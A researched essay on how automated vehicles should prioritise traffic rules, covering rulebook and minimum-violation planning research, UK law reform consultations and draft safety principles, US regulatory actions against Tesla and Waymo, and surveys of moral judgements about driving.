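Suppose that clearance strictly outranks the solid line, and the solid line strictly outranks progress. Squeezing past is ruled out first because it is the only path that breaks the clearance rule. Waiting then beats crossing because it keeps the car off the line. The 300 seconds of delay make no difference. The robotaxi would still wait, possibly indefinitely, if the owner had abandoned the van and the car needed only a tenth of a second over the line.

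The weighted sum in the last column adds 100 penalty points for each missing metre of clearance, 20 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of delay. Squeezing past now has the lowest total, so the car saves its passenger five minutes by passing too close to the cyclist. If an engineer doubled the clearance penalty, squeezing past would score 220 and the car would cross the line instead. But if traffic filled the opposite lane, the car could only wait or squeeze past, and it would squeeze past whenever it expected a delay of more than 220 seconds. With any finite weight on clearance, a long enough delay would outweigh the cyclist's safety.

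An exception for obstructions would stop the endless waiting. Developers could rewrite the solid-line rule so that time over the line doesn't count while a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the opposite lane is clear. Crossing the line would then violate no rule, so the car would choose it over squeezing past the van, which still violates the clearance rule. Ranking progress above the solid-line rule would also get the robotaxi past the van, but it's a much broader change, because the car would then cross solid lines anywhere to save a second. Someone would still have to define what counts as an obstruction, since a van at a red light is stationary too, and in a state like California the developer would be adding an exception that the traffic code does not contain.

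Another option is to keep clearance at the top and rank the solid line and progress equally below it, combining those two with the weights above. Crossing then has a penalty of 120 and waiting has a penalty of 300, so the car crosses. It would do so whenever it expected to wait more than two minutes, but no delay could make it squeeze past the cyclist. That seems close to what a patient human driver would do. However, it depends on treating a second over the line as equivalent to 20 seconds of delay, a figure with no basis in any traffic code.

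If the developers don't rank the solid-line rule against the progress rule, the rulebook excludes squeezing past but leaves the other two paths unranked. People do care which of these the car takes, although Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as freedom for developers to settle details that nobody cares about. This would be a sensible place to consult an intuition layer, because both remaining paths give the cyclist her full clearance and a wrong answer would do limited harm.

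Censi and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a car can stop behind an obstacle, pass close to it within the lane, or go round it over the lane boundary. They rank getting past the obstacle above both clearance and lane keeping, so stopping always comes last. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the car passes close to the obstacle, and if the order is reversed, it crosses the boundary. Their top priority is reasonable for a fallen branch, but if the obstacle were a cyclist, it would put passing too close to her ahead of waiting.

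Developers can extend a rulebook in three ways that provably never reverse a strict preference it already contains: adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook with the priorities it cares about, and manufacturers could fill in the rest. A new rule anywhere above the bottom could overturn earlier choices.

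### Searching for the smallest violation

A rulebook only compares paths, so the motion planner still has to find good ones. Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues propose in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) that the car do this only after failing to find a path that keeps every rule and failing to repair one that nearly does. Because the manoeuvre breaks a rule on purpose, they want a safety operator or an automatic checker to approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

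They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a path breaks a rule and so provides the violation scores.

Under strict priority, the planner usually takes one rule at a time. It finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, discards every path that scores higher, and repeats this for the next rule. This is slow when there are many rules. Strict comparison is also far too sensitive to trivial differences. A path that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next beats one that scores 3.006 and 2.

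Halder and colleagues deal with both problems by sorting the scores into numbered bands. Speeding by half a kilometre per hour might fall into the same band as speeding by one, and speeding by ten into a much higher band. The planner then combines the bands into a single number in which each rule has its own place value.

In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and its rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order. A collision counts 32, each band of lost progress 4 and each band of lane departure 1. A path that goes round the vehicle and returns promptly to its lane is in bands 0, 1 and 1, which gives 5. One that never leaves the lane but makes little progress is in bands 0, 5 and 0, which gives 20. One that collides is in bands 1, 4 and 0, which gives 48. The car goes round because that path has the lowest score. The weights in an ordinary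 cost function are moral judgements, but the values 32, 4 and 1 only have to be large enough to stop lower rules from outweighing higher ones. The moral judgements here are the order of the rules and the edges of the bands.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, the collection the Munich researchers used for their ethical planner. It averaged 0.38 seconds per plan. Their version of the rule-by-rule search took 4.9 seconds and found no acceptable path in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where both methods worked, the paths were almost equally good. The new planner is a large improvement, but a car at 30 miles an hour still covers about five metres in 0.38 seconds, which matters if a pedestrian has just stepped out.

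This test ranks twelve rules in a different order from the example. Staying in lane is sixth, and keeping to the schedule is last. A rule about maintaining the flow of traffic is tenth, but it does not apply when there is a slow vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the robotaxi followed this order literally, it would stay behind the van, whereas under the example's three-rule order it would go round.

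### Giving up strict priority for speed

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans much faster by relaxing the ranking. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary. The controller groups nine families of rules into four tiers. It squares each breach and multiplies the result by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort or 1 for efficiency. It makes a new plan ten times a second. With a limit on computing time, the median plan took about 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104.

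Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one. Their published settings imply, for example, that the controller penalises coming about 2 centimetres inside the 3-metre collision buffer as heavily as exceeding the speed limit by 11 km/h. The controller therefore has the same fault as the weighted sum for the van, though its weights favour safety far more heavily.

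Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, and a separate program scored its driving against 25 rules. They report two of those rules separately because a car scores better on them by staying close to the recorded vehicle's path. A car that went round an obstacle when the recorded driver had waited could lose marks on these two rules without driving any worse.

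The controller's average compliance with the sixteen safety and regulatory rules was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the recorded driving and 91.8 and 91.5 for two simpler planners. These percentages are not safety rates, because moments when a rule does not apply count as compliance. The controller fell further behind the recorded driving on some individual rules, by 2.9 percentage points on staying off surfaces not meant for cars and by 2.3 points on speed limits. Its compliance on the distance left when passing cyclists was 98.9 per cent, against 99.3 for the recorded driving, a difference that could easily be chance.

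When all four tiers carried the same penalty, the average shortfall against the recorded driving on the sixteen rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Making all the penalties severe increased it to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the order of the tiers and not from strictness alone.

The controller also records how far it relaxed each rule in every plan. It relaxed the route-following rule on about 17 per cent of steps, compared with 2.5 per cent for the collision buffer and 1.6 per cent for the speed limit. An investigator could use this log to see which rules the car relaxed and by how much, which is hard to reconstruct from an ordinary cost function.

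### When the car can't be sure of the scores

The van hides part of the opposite lane, so the robotaxi cannot measure exactly how much clearance it would have when crossing. Under strict priority with clearance as the top rule, even a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an oncoming car makes crossing worse than waiting, so the exception for obstructions no longer helps.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) solves this by giving each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. The violation score becomes the amount by which a path's risk exceeds the threshold, so all paths below the threshold tie and the car can use the lower rules to choose between them. Suppose the threshold for clearance is 0.01 and crossing has a risk of 0.004 because of the hidden stretch of road. Crossing then ties with waiting on clearance, and with the exception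 in place the robotaxi goes round the van. If a long lorry hid more of the road and raised the risk to 0.02, the robotaxi would wait.

Designers also have to choose how to measure risk. An average can obscure a rare disaster, but with a worst-case measure the car might never cross. Wongpiromsarn uses a compromise called conditional value at risk, which averages a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

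She tested the method on a simulated car merging between two others on a motorway. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, not make the car behind brake too hard, keep a three-second gap, and keep the ride comfortable. The second rule limited the other car's braking to 2.75 m/s². The initial path exceeded this by 0.28 m/s², but within a millisecond the algorithm found one that did not. It reached its final path within 22 milliseconds, under its 50-millisecond time limit. Those times exclude the roughly 370 simulations each plan needed to estimate the risks. Wongpiromsarn says that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulations, in which case the result is only as reliable as the network's estimates.

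The thresholds need as much justification as the order of the rules. Goodall asks how certain a car must be before it crosses the line. A risk-aware rulebook lets developers set that threshold, but they still have to decide what it should be.

### Comparing a ranking with people's preferences

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests driving software against a ranked set of rules. Its 19 rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so it ranks groups of rules instead. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions, come first. Below them are rules about keeping to the correct part of the road, rules that promote safer traffic, rules that make the car predictable, and precautions against possible future risks. Progress and passenger comfort come last.

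Chang and colleagues compared this order with an existing set of human judgements about pairs of paths in 92 driving scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for an earlier rulebook and 82.3 per cent for a machine-learning model trained on the judgements. The typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so the rulebook is probably close to the best achievable in practice. However, the data did not allow them to include progress or comfort, so the result is no evidence about whether people would want the robotaxi to wait behind the van, which is a conflict between progress and the solid line.

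Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86 per cent. Each order seems to have been scored on the same judgements used to choose it, so some of the gain may be overfitting. Still, one of the changes makes sense. In a scenario where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default order favoured changing lanes to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians themselves had come close to it. The order chosen for that scenario ranked predictability above the extra clearance.

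Chang and colleagues give other examples. An ambulance on duty may need to rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road. At a crowded junction, predictability may matter more than usual because hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes should give higher priority to keeping its distance from other vehicles.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. In the default version, the car is on the wrong side of the road if any part of it is. When Chang and colleagues checked only the car's centre point, the rulebook's choice changed for 69 pairs of paths, and agreement fell by about two points. A robotaxi that put only its left wheels over the line to get round the van would break the default version but not the centre-point version.

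The benchmark has 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs on it, and at least one rule was broken in 77 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. The most useful finding for developers was that the runs produced hundreds of different combinations of broken rules. In one run of a scene, the car hit an oncoming vehicle that was turning across its path. In another, it avoided the crash by swerving off the road. Ranking the rules distinguishes these two outcomes, which could look alike in a simple count of breaches.

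### Where the order comes from

A planner can follow a ranking of rules perfectly even if nobody has shown that the ranking is right. Researchers mostly stipulate their rankings, and the published ones differ. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) ranks rules about distance first, then right of way, then speed, then other behaviour. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks staying in lane above keeping up speed, so in one test the car stops behind a stationary vehicle instead of changing lanes. In another test, it passes a double-parked vehicle because it has room to do so within its lane.

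Some planners also require rankings that the law does not provide. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a structure in which each rule ranks above, below or equal to every other. The control software can then always compare two rules, but developers can no longer leave a disputed ranking undecided.

In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. They split the rule against collisions in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else causes. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. D'Amato and colleagues would reach the same result from the duty of care, and the same objection applies. If the obstacle is a person who has stepped out carelessly, the car would kill her to avoid a light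 scrape for which it was to blame. A developer who found this monstrous could swap the two rules, and the planner would apply the new order just as strictly.

Censi and colleagues say the priorities should ideally come from national regulation based on public debate, though they also think cars could learn some of them from data. Public debate could probably establish that avoiding collisions matters more than obeying lane markings. It is less likely to produce a separate ranking for every kind of scene, and the results from *ScenicRules* suggest that a single ranking will sometimes be wrong.

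Developers could give the car several rulebooks and let it switch between them, but it would then need to recognise which scene it is in before it could apply any ranking. A siren is fairly easy to detect, but deciding whether the pedestrians or the car caused them to be so close requires a judgement about responsibility, which an intuition layer might have to make. If that layer mistook the double-parked van for the end of a queue, the robotaxi would choose the wrong rulebook and wait, even though the planner had made no mistake.

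## Rules that human drivers routinely break, and who may let software break them

Most breaches of the traffic code happen when nobody is in danger. Drivers go 75 mph where the limit is 65 because everyone around them does, roll through stop signs when nothing is coming, and stop in loading bays to let passengers out. The necessity defence doesn't cover these breaches, but police officers ignore most of them.

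Naturalistic driving means driving as most people do, including their routine breaches of traffic law. A developer can program this deliberately, with a rule that lets the car match the speed of traffic, or it can be a by-product of training a network on recordings of human drivers. In both cases a whole fleet will break the law every day, and it is unclear who has the authority to allow that.

### The case for driving like everyone else

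Supporters of naturalistic driving argue mainly that it is more predictable. A driver following another car up to a stop sign often expects it to slow to a crawl and keep going. If that car is a robotaxi that stops completely at an empty intersection, the driver behind may run into it. The law would probably blame that driver, but the robotaxi's passenger could still get whiplash.

The argument is more familiar for speed. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, received similar arguments when they reviewed the rules for self-driving vehicles. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019)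 sets out the responses to their first consultation. Canada's transport department suggested that manufacturers might reasonably let cars go 5 to 10 km/h over the limit in mixed traffic, since research has linked differences in speed between vehicles to collisions. Zurich Insurance added that slow automated vehicles might frustrate other drivers. It pointed to the A9 in Scotland, which became safer after the government raised the limit for lorries from 40 to 50 mph.

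The A9 is a poor example because the government changed the speed limit for lorries rather than letting them break it. The authorities also introduced average-speed cameras along the road at the same time, which could account for the improvement.

The wider evidence on speed differences is mixed. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways found that cars travelling much slower or much faster than average crashed more often than those near the average speed. But many of the slow cars were probably turning or pulling out, which is dangerous for other reasons. In a 1997 study in Adelaide, Craig Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars that had crashed and compared them with the speeds of other cars passing the same places. Where the limit was 60 km/h, they found that the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and they found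 no extra risk for slower cars. Robotaxis do most of their driving on city streets, so the Adelaide result is more relevant to them.

Driving faster also lengthens the stopping distance. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², as in the earlier pedestrian example. If it can just stop in time from 30 mph, then from 35 mph it will hit the pedestrian at about 19 mph.

The case for matching traffic is stronger on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians and everyone else may be doing 80 mph, but it is easy to exaggerate. One respondent to the Commissions mentioned that British lorries have their speed capped at 56 mph, so a self-driving car that kept to the 70 mph limit would still be faster than the lorries.

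### The case for keeping to the code

Gerdes's point that automated cars have no legal basis for speeding holds even where the police tolerate it. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes offences in England and Wales, told the Commissions that tolerances concern enforcement and do not permit anyone to drive above the limit. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, explained that the tolerances exist to allow for inaccurate old speedometers and brief lapses of attention, neither of which should affect an automated car. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road safety group, found it hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability for a collision if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law.

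He and his colleagues at Ford also want legislators to keep control of how fleets drive. If a city lowers the limit outside a school from 30 mph to 20, a fleet that follows traffic will keep doing 27 as long as human drivers do. The problem would grow with the fleet, because once most cars were automated, they would mainly be following one another. Their speed would then depend on the recordings developers had trained them on, which voters would have had no say in.

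Decades of lax enforcement are some evidence that the public accepts speeding, since a government that wanted everyone to keep to the limit could install far more cameras. But people tolerate speeding for many reasons, including the cost of policing and the hope of getting away with it themselves, so their tolerance doesn't show that they want a company to speed systematically.

Gerdes's position seems right for speed in towns. It is harder to accept for rules that the authorities do not expect anyone to follow exactly. The Commissions tried to find out how people would treat three such rules.

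### Three questions for the British public

In *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. They chose these as examples of a much larger problem. Software developers had asked for a "digital highway code", a complete, machine-readable set of road rules and their exceptions. The Commissions thought such a code desirable but extremely difficult to produce, because many exceptions are left to common sense or prosecutors' discretion.

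In an American experiment, researchers recorded a car's speed over a drive of just over an hour and asked 52 programmers to write software that would count the speeding offences. Some were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. The programs counted anything from 0 to 932 offences in the same drive. Much of the variation came from how much tolerance the programmers allowed and when they thought one offence ended and the next began.

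This is the consultation that Reed and colleagues cited when they argued against fixed rules. Not everyone answered every question.

| Should software ever be allowed to… | Number who answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 (52%) |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 (37%) |
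| exceed the speed limit within police tolerances? | 123 | about half |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 |

These figures help in understanding the arguments but don't measure public opinion, because the respondents were mostly companies, lawyers, campaign groups and interested individuals who had chosen to reply.

The law on driving on the pavement is stricter than ordinary behaviour. The Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses driving on a footpath to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. An 1835 act that still applies in England forbids it with no express exception. The Highway Code advises drivers making way for an ambulance to "avoid" mounting the kerb, which is not quite a ban. Drivers also mount the kerb on narrow streets to let an oncoming car pass, though the emergency exception does not cover this.

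Those in favour mostly argued that software should have the same options as a person. Transport for London wanted cars to be able to make judgement calls in unusual situations. Opponents made some good practical points. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, said swerving would very rarely be the best response where the limit is 30 mph. The car's sensors might not see someone stepping out of a garden, and others warned that hitting the kerb could burst a tyre. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80 per cent of those who answered, said automated vehicles should never mount the pavement.

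More respondents would allow a car to mount the pavement for an ambulance than to prevent a crash. This is understandable, because a car making way for an ambulance can creep up the kerb at walking pace after checking that the pavement is clear, whereas a car avoiding a crash has to mount it at speed. Volvo sensibly suggested that, in both cases, a car should not be designed to use the pavement if it cannot deal with the conflicts that arise there.

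British police guidance indicates a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the speed limit by at least 10 per cent plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 zone and 79 in a 70 zone. The Commissions asked whether software should be able to use this margin. They gave three possible reasons: to overtake quickly and avoid a collision, to avoid braking sharply on entering a lower limit, and to keep traffic flowing.

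About 60 respondents said that automated cars should never speed, and a similar number said that they sometimes should. The RAC, a motoring organisation, found much more support for speeding when it polled 2,201 motorists on its panel. Of these, 85 per cent would allow it for safety, 75 per cent to prevent sharp braking and 68 per cent to maintain the flow of traffic.

The second reason is popular but the weakest. A car with a map can slow down gradually before the limit changes. One company gave the example of a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down vehicle appears ahead in the outside lane, so that the car has to speed up to get past and pull in. PACTS replied that the software should avoid getting into such situations. That is a reasonable design goal, but it doesn't settle what the car should do once it is in one, and if a collision is imminent, this is one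 of the emergencies that Gerdes would excuse anyway. The remaining argument, about traffic flow, has poor evidence behind it. Transport Systems Catapult also predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit, as manufacturers competed to offer the faster car.

### Edging through pedestrians

The third question upset some respondents. About 60 of the 125 were strongly opposed, and one called it a "crazy question". But in one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. When a human driver leaving a busy car park creeps forward, people move because the car might touch them.

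Charles Fox, who studies how vehicles and pedestrians interact, defended the practice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. He argued that if pedestrians know a car will always yield, they will always step in front of it, and it will never get anywhere. So the car must pose a credible threat and have a small probability of carrying it out.

Even a small chance that a car won't yield can deter a pedestrian from stepping out in front of it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that stepping out saves him 5 seconds and that he would accept a 10,000-second delay to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 5 in 10,000, so a car that failed to yield once in 2,000 times would be just enough to deter him.

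The argument's weak point is its assumption that the car has to threaten injury. Fox himself allowed that it might inflict "some other negative utility". Another respondent, to provoke debate, suggested increasingly strident alarms or a spray of water. If a soaking is as bad as losing 30 seconds, the car has to spray only a little more than one person in six. That would be unpleasant, and a poor way to treat someone who had stopped to help a casualty, but it would not put anyone in hospital. Experience also counts against the claim that a very cautious car can make no progress. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

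Other respondents drew finer distinctions. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately making contact with them. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging when the pedestrians were moving but not when they were standing still, since they might be unable to move. Both distinctions would be fairly easy to program. Recognising that a crowd has gathered round an injured person is harder, and an intuition layer would have to supply that sort of judgement.

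Many respondents wanted to leave the problem to the "user-in-charge", the Commissions' term for a person in the vehicle who can take over the controls. This would make somebody answerable, but it would not work when a robotaxi is carrying a child or a passenger who cannot drive.

### What the Commissions recommended

By 2019 the Commissions had concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a working group of developers and regulators with an independent chair, modelled on one in Singapore. A technical standard published there in January 2019 ranks road rules by importance, with safety first and traffic flow second. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car.

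*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, recommends that the government set up a forum on how road rules should apply to automated driving. The forum could propose changes but not make them. Of the 75 people and organisations who commented, 71 agreed with the proposal and none disagreed, perhaps because supporting a forum did not require them to take a position on mounting kerbs or speeding. Mobileye supported the forum but still thought a precise digital code was possible and could be based on its own RSS model.

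The Commissions were more definite about what should happen after a breach. They recommended that the police and local authorities refer traffic infractions by self-driving vehicles to a regulator, which would deal with the company that had obtained the vehicle's authorisation. The regulator would first ask how and why the breach had happened, rather than simply issue a £130 fine as a driver might receive. The company could challenge the finding, and sanctions would run from warnings and civil penalties to suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. The process would also cover minor breaches. FirstGroup, a bus company, observed that a self-driving car straying over a bus lane marking could delay up to 100 people.

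### The Automated Vehicles Act and the draft safety principles

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of the system it creates is not yet running. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

To be authorised under the act, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This test allows for mistakes, since no software will read every sign correctly. It does not suit naturalistic driving, because a car programmed to do 74 mph in a 70 zone whenever the traffic does so is certain to commit an infraction.

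The act also requires the transport secretary to publish a Statement of Safety Principles to guide authorisation decisions and the yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles, published on 17 June. It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which the government considers higher than the average driver's.

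Three of the ten principles are relevant to rules that human drivers routinely break. Under Principle 1, self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and road markings. Under Principle 5, they should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. Under Principle 10, when the government judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers or using data from them, those drivers should be sober and attentive, and should "follow traffic rules".

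Principle 10 makes it hard for a developer to defend a rolling stop by showing that ordinary drivers do the same. It does not forbid training on recordings of drivers who break rules, but it weakens the usual argument for copying them. The draft is less clear about what happens when Principles 1 and 5 conflict. For example, a car that stops fully at an empty junction obeys Principle 1 but may go against Principle 5 by surprising the driver behind. The draft does not rank the principles, and there are no published tolerances like those the police use for speeding.

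The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry. The minister told Parliament that he expected to lay the final version before it in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Britain's draft would therefore not let software speed, and it covers the pavement and crowd cases only through general language about minimising harm and being considerate to pedestrians.

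### Design choices and errors in the United States

American regulators have handled far more breaches, because the cars are already on the road there. Some of those breaches were deliberate and others were mistakes, and the remedies ought to differ. Richard Morris of Innovate UK, a government agency that funds new technology, gave the Law Commissions a useful way to tell them apart. He wanted developers to document how they expect a car to behave in difficult situations. If the car behaved as documented and the outcome was unacceptable, the developer should change its policy, but if the car did something else, the developer should look for a fault.

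From 2020, Tesla deliberately let its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only if the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers are less careful. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars in February 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla had in effect written its own exception to the stop-sign rule, and the regulator would not accept it even with those conditions.

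In October 2025 the same regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The 58 initial reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla presumably did not intend this behaviour, but a network trained on human driving can pick up habits that no engineer chose. Such a habit is neither a deliberate policy nor simply a fault, though it seems reasonable to treat it as a policy once the developer knows about it and leaves it in place. Responsibility is also unclear because Full Self-Driving requires human supervision, so a police officer would ticket someone who did not choose the manoeuvre.

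Waymo's cars sometimes break parking rules deliberately. San Francisco gave them 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines of about $65,000. The company said a car will sometimes stop briefly in a commercial loading zone if the alternatives are a congested main road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Many people would make the same choice. But at an average of $110 a ticket, the fine works more like a fee than a ban, and the company can decide when it is worth paying.

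Californian police long had nobody to ticket when a driverless car committed a moving offence. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go, saying their citation books had no box for a robot. Under AB 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice is not itself a fine, but it lets the DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, see when the same breach keeps recurring.

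On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after repeated errors. The restriction covers both the company's passenger service and its driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). In the main incident, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

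Waymo said that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But Nusca also describes an earlier restriction, in May, after similar incidents. Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Its cars also kept passing stopped school buses after an attempted fix. The freeway bar will last until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company has suspended driverless freeway trips in every market.

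The DMV was probably right not to decide the matter on the crash figures alone. An average over 270 million miles, most of them presumably not on freeways, is little help in estimating the danger to a road crew when a car drives into a closed lane. Every car in the fleet also runs much the same software, so three of them could make the same mistake in the same place.

None of this was naturalistic driving, since human drivers do not routinely enter closed lanes. The Law Commissions expected most infractions to be errors like these, caused by missed signs and out-of-date maps. There is little need to ask whether such errors should be permitted, because the developer does not want them either. The regulator has to decide how many to tolerate and whether the company is correcting them fast enough.

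### Four ways to authorise a breach

For deliberate breaches, there are broadly four ways to give permission.

| Method | Who decides | Who answers for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the rule | Legislature or road authority | Nobody, as there is no longer a breach, though the duty of care still applies | The higher lorry limit on the A9 |
| Publish a tolerance | Police, prosecutors or a regulator | The developer in theory, but it faces no penalty within the margin | British guidance on speeding penalties |
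| Leave it to the developer | Engineers and managers | The developer, if a regulator notices and objects | Tesla's rolling stops |
| Judge each case afterwards | Regulator or court | The developer, once it has explained itself | The regulator in the Law Commissions' scheme |

Amending the rule is the most honest method, because the permission is public and anyone can argue about it beforehand. It can also deal with the double-parked van. In Britain a driver may cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a robotaxi there would need no special permission, and California could copy the exception. An amendment can also apply to only one class of road user. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs since 1982, and a legislature could do the same for software that had been shown to be safe at empty junctions. British insurers would object,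 because they want the same rules for people and machines to avoid confusion. The greater drawback is that legislators are slow and have to describe the exception in advance.

A tolerance is quicker, but it suits people better than software. A human driver treats the margin as protection against a lapse and does not know exactly where it ends, whereas a planner can hold 34 mph in a 30 mph zone all day. If the authorities are content with that, they might as well raise the limit. Otherwise, they should allow software only enough margin to cover its measurement error. Tolerances make more sense for brief breaches with an obvious end, such as a ten-second stop in an empty loading bay.

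Letting developers choose produces the fastest and most detailed answers. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop were more precise than anything in a traffic code. But developers have a commercial interest in the result. Fox told the Commissions that a carmaker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown interest in programming its vehicles to match that image when they negotiate with other road users. Developers' discretion is easier to accept when they must disclose their choices to a regulator, who can refuse them before the software reaches the road. Tesla's feature had been in use for more than a year before the regulator intervened.

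The law judges human drivers case by case, after the fact. This works best for situations that nobody foresaw, but badly for a breach that a fleet repeats thousands of times before anyone rules on it. The first ruling therefore has to bind the developer for the future. If the DMV decided that a robotaxi had been wrong to pass a double-parked van on a particular street, the company should have to change the software in all its cars. If the DMV decided that the robotaxi had been right, other companies should be able to rely on that ruling. Parking tickets do neither, because each one settles only a single stop.

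## What studies show about people's moral judgements on driving

Somebody has to judge which breaches of the traffic code are reasonable, whoever authorises them. An intuition layer would rely on human judgement to do this, which makes sense only if people judge driving fairly consistently. Since 2015, psychologists have been testing whether they do. They began with judgements about crashes in which somebody had to die, and only recently turned to ordinary traffic.

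### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans, with about 1,900 participants in all. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76 per cent thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23 per cent of its 451 participants approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

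People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that put its passengers first and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

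People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, even by sacrificing their own passengers, but they would rather ride in a car that protects them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. A law requiring cars to minimise casualties might lead to more deaths overall by discouraging people from using a safer technology.

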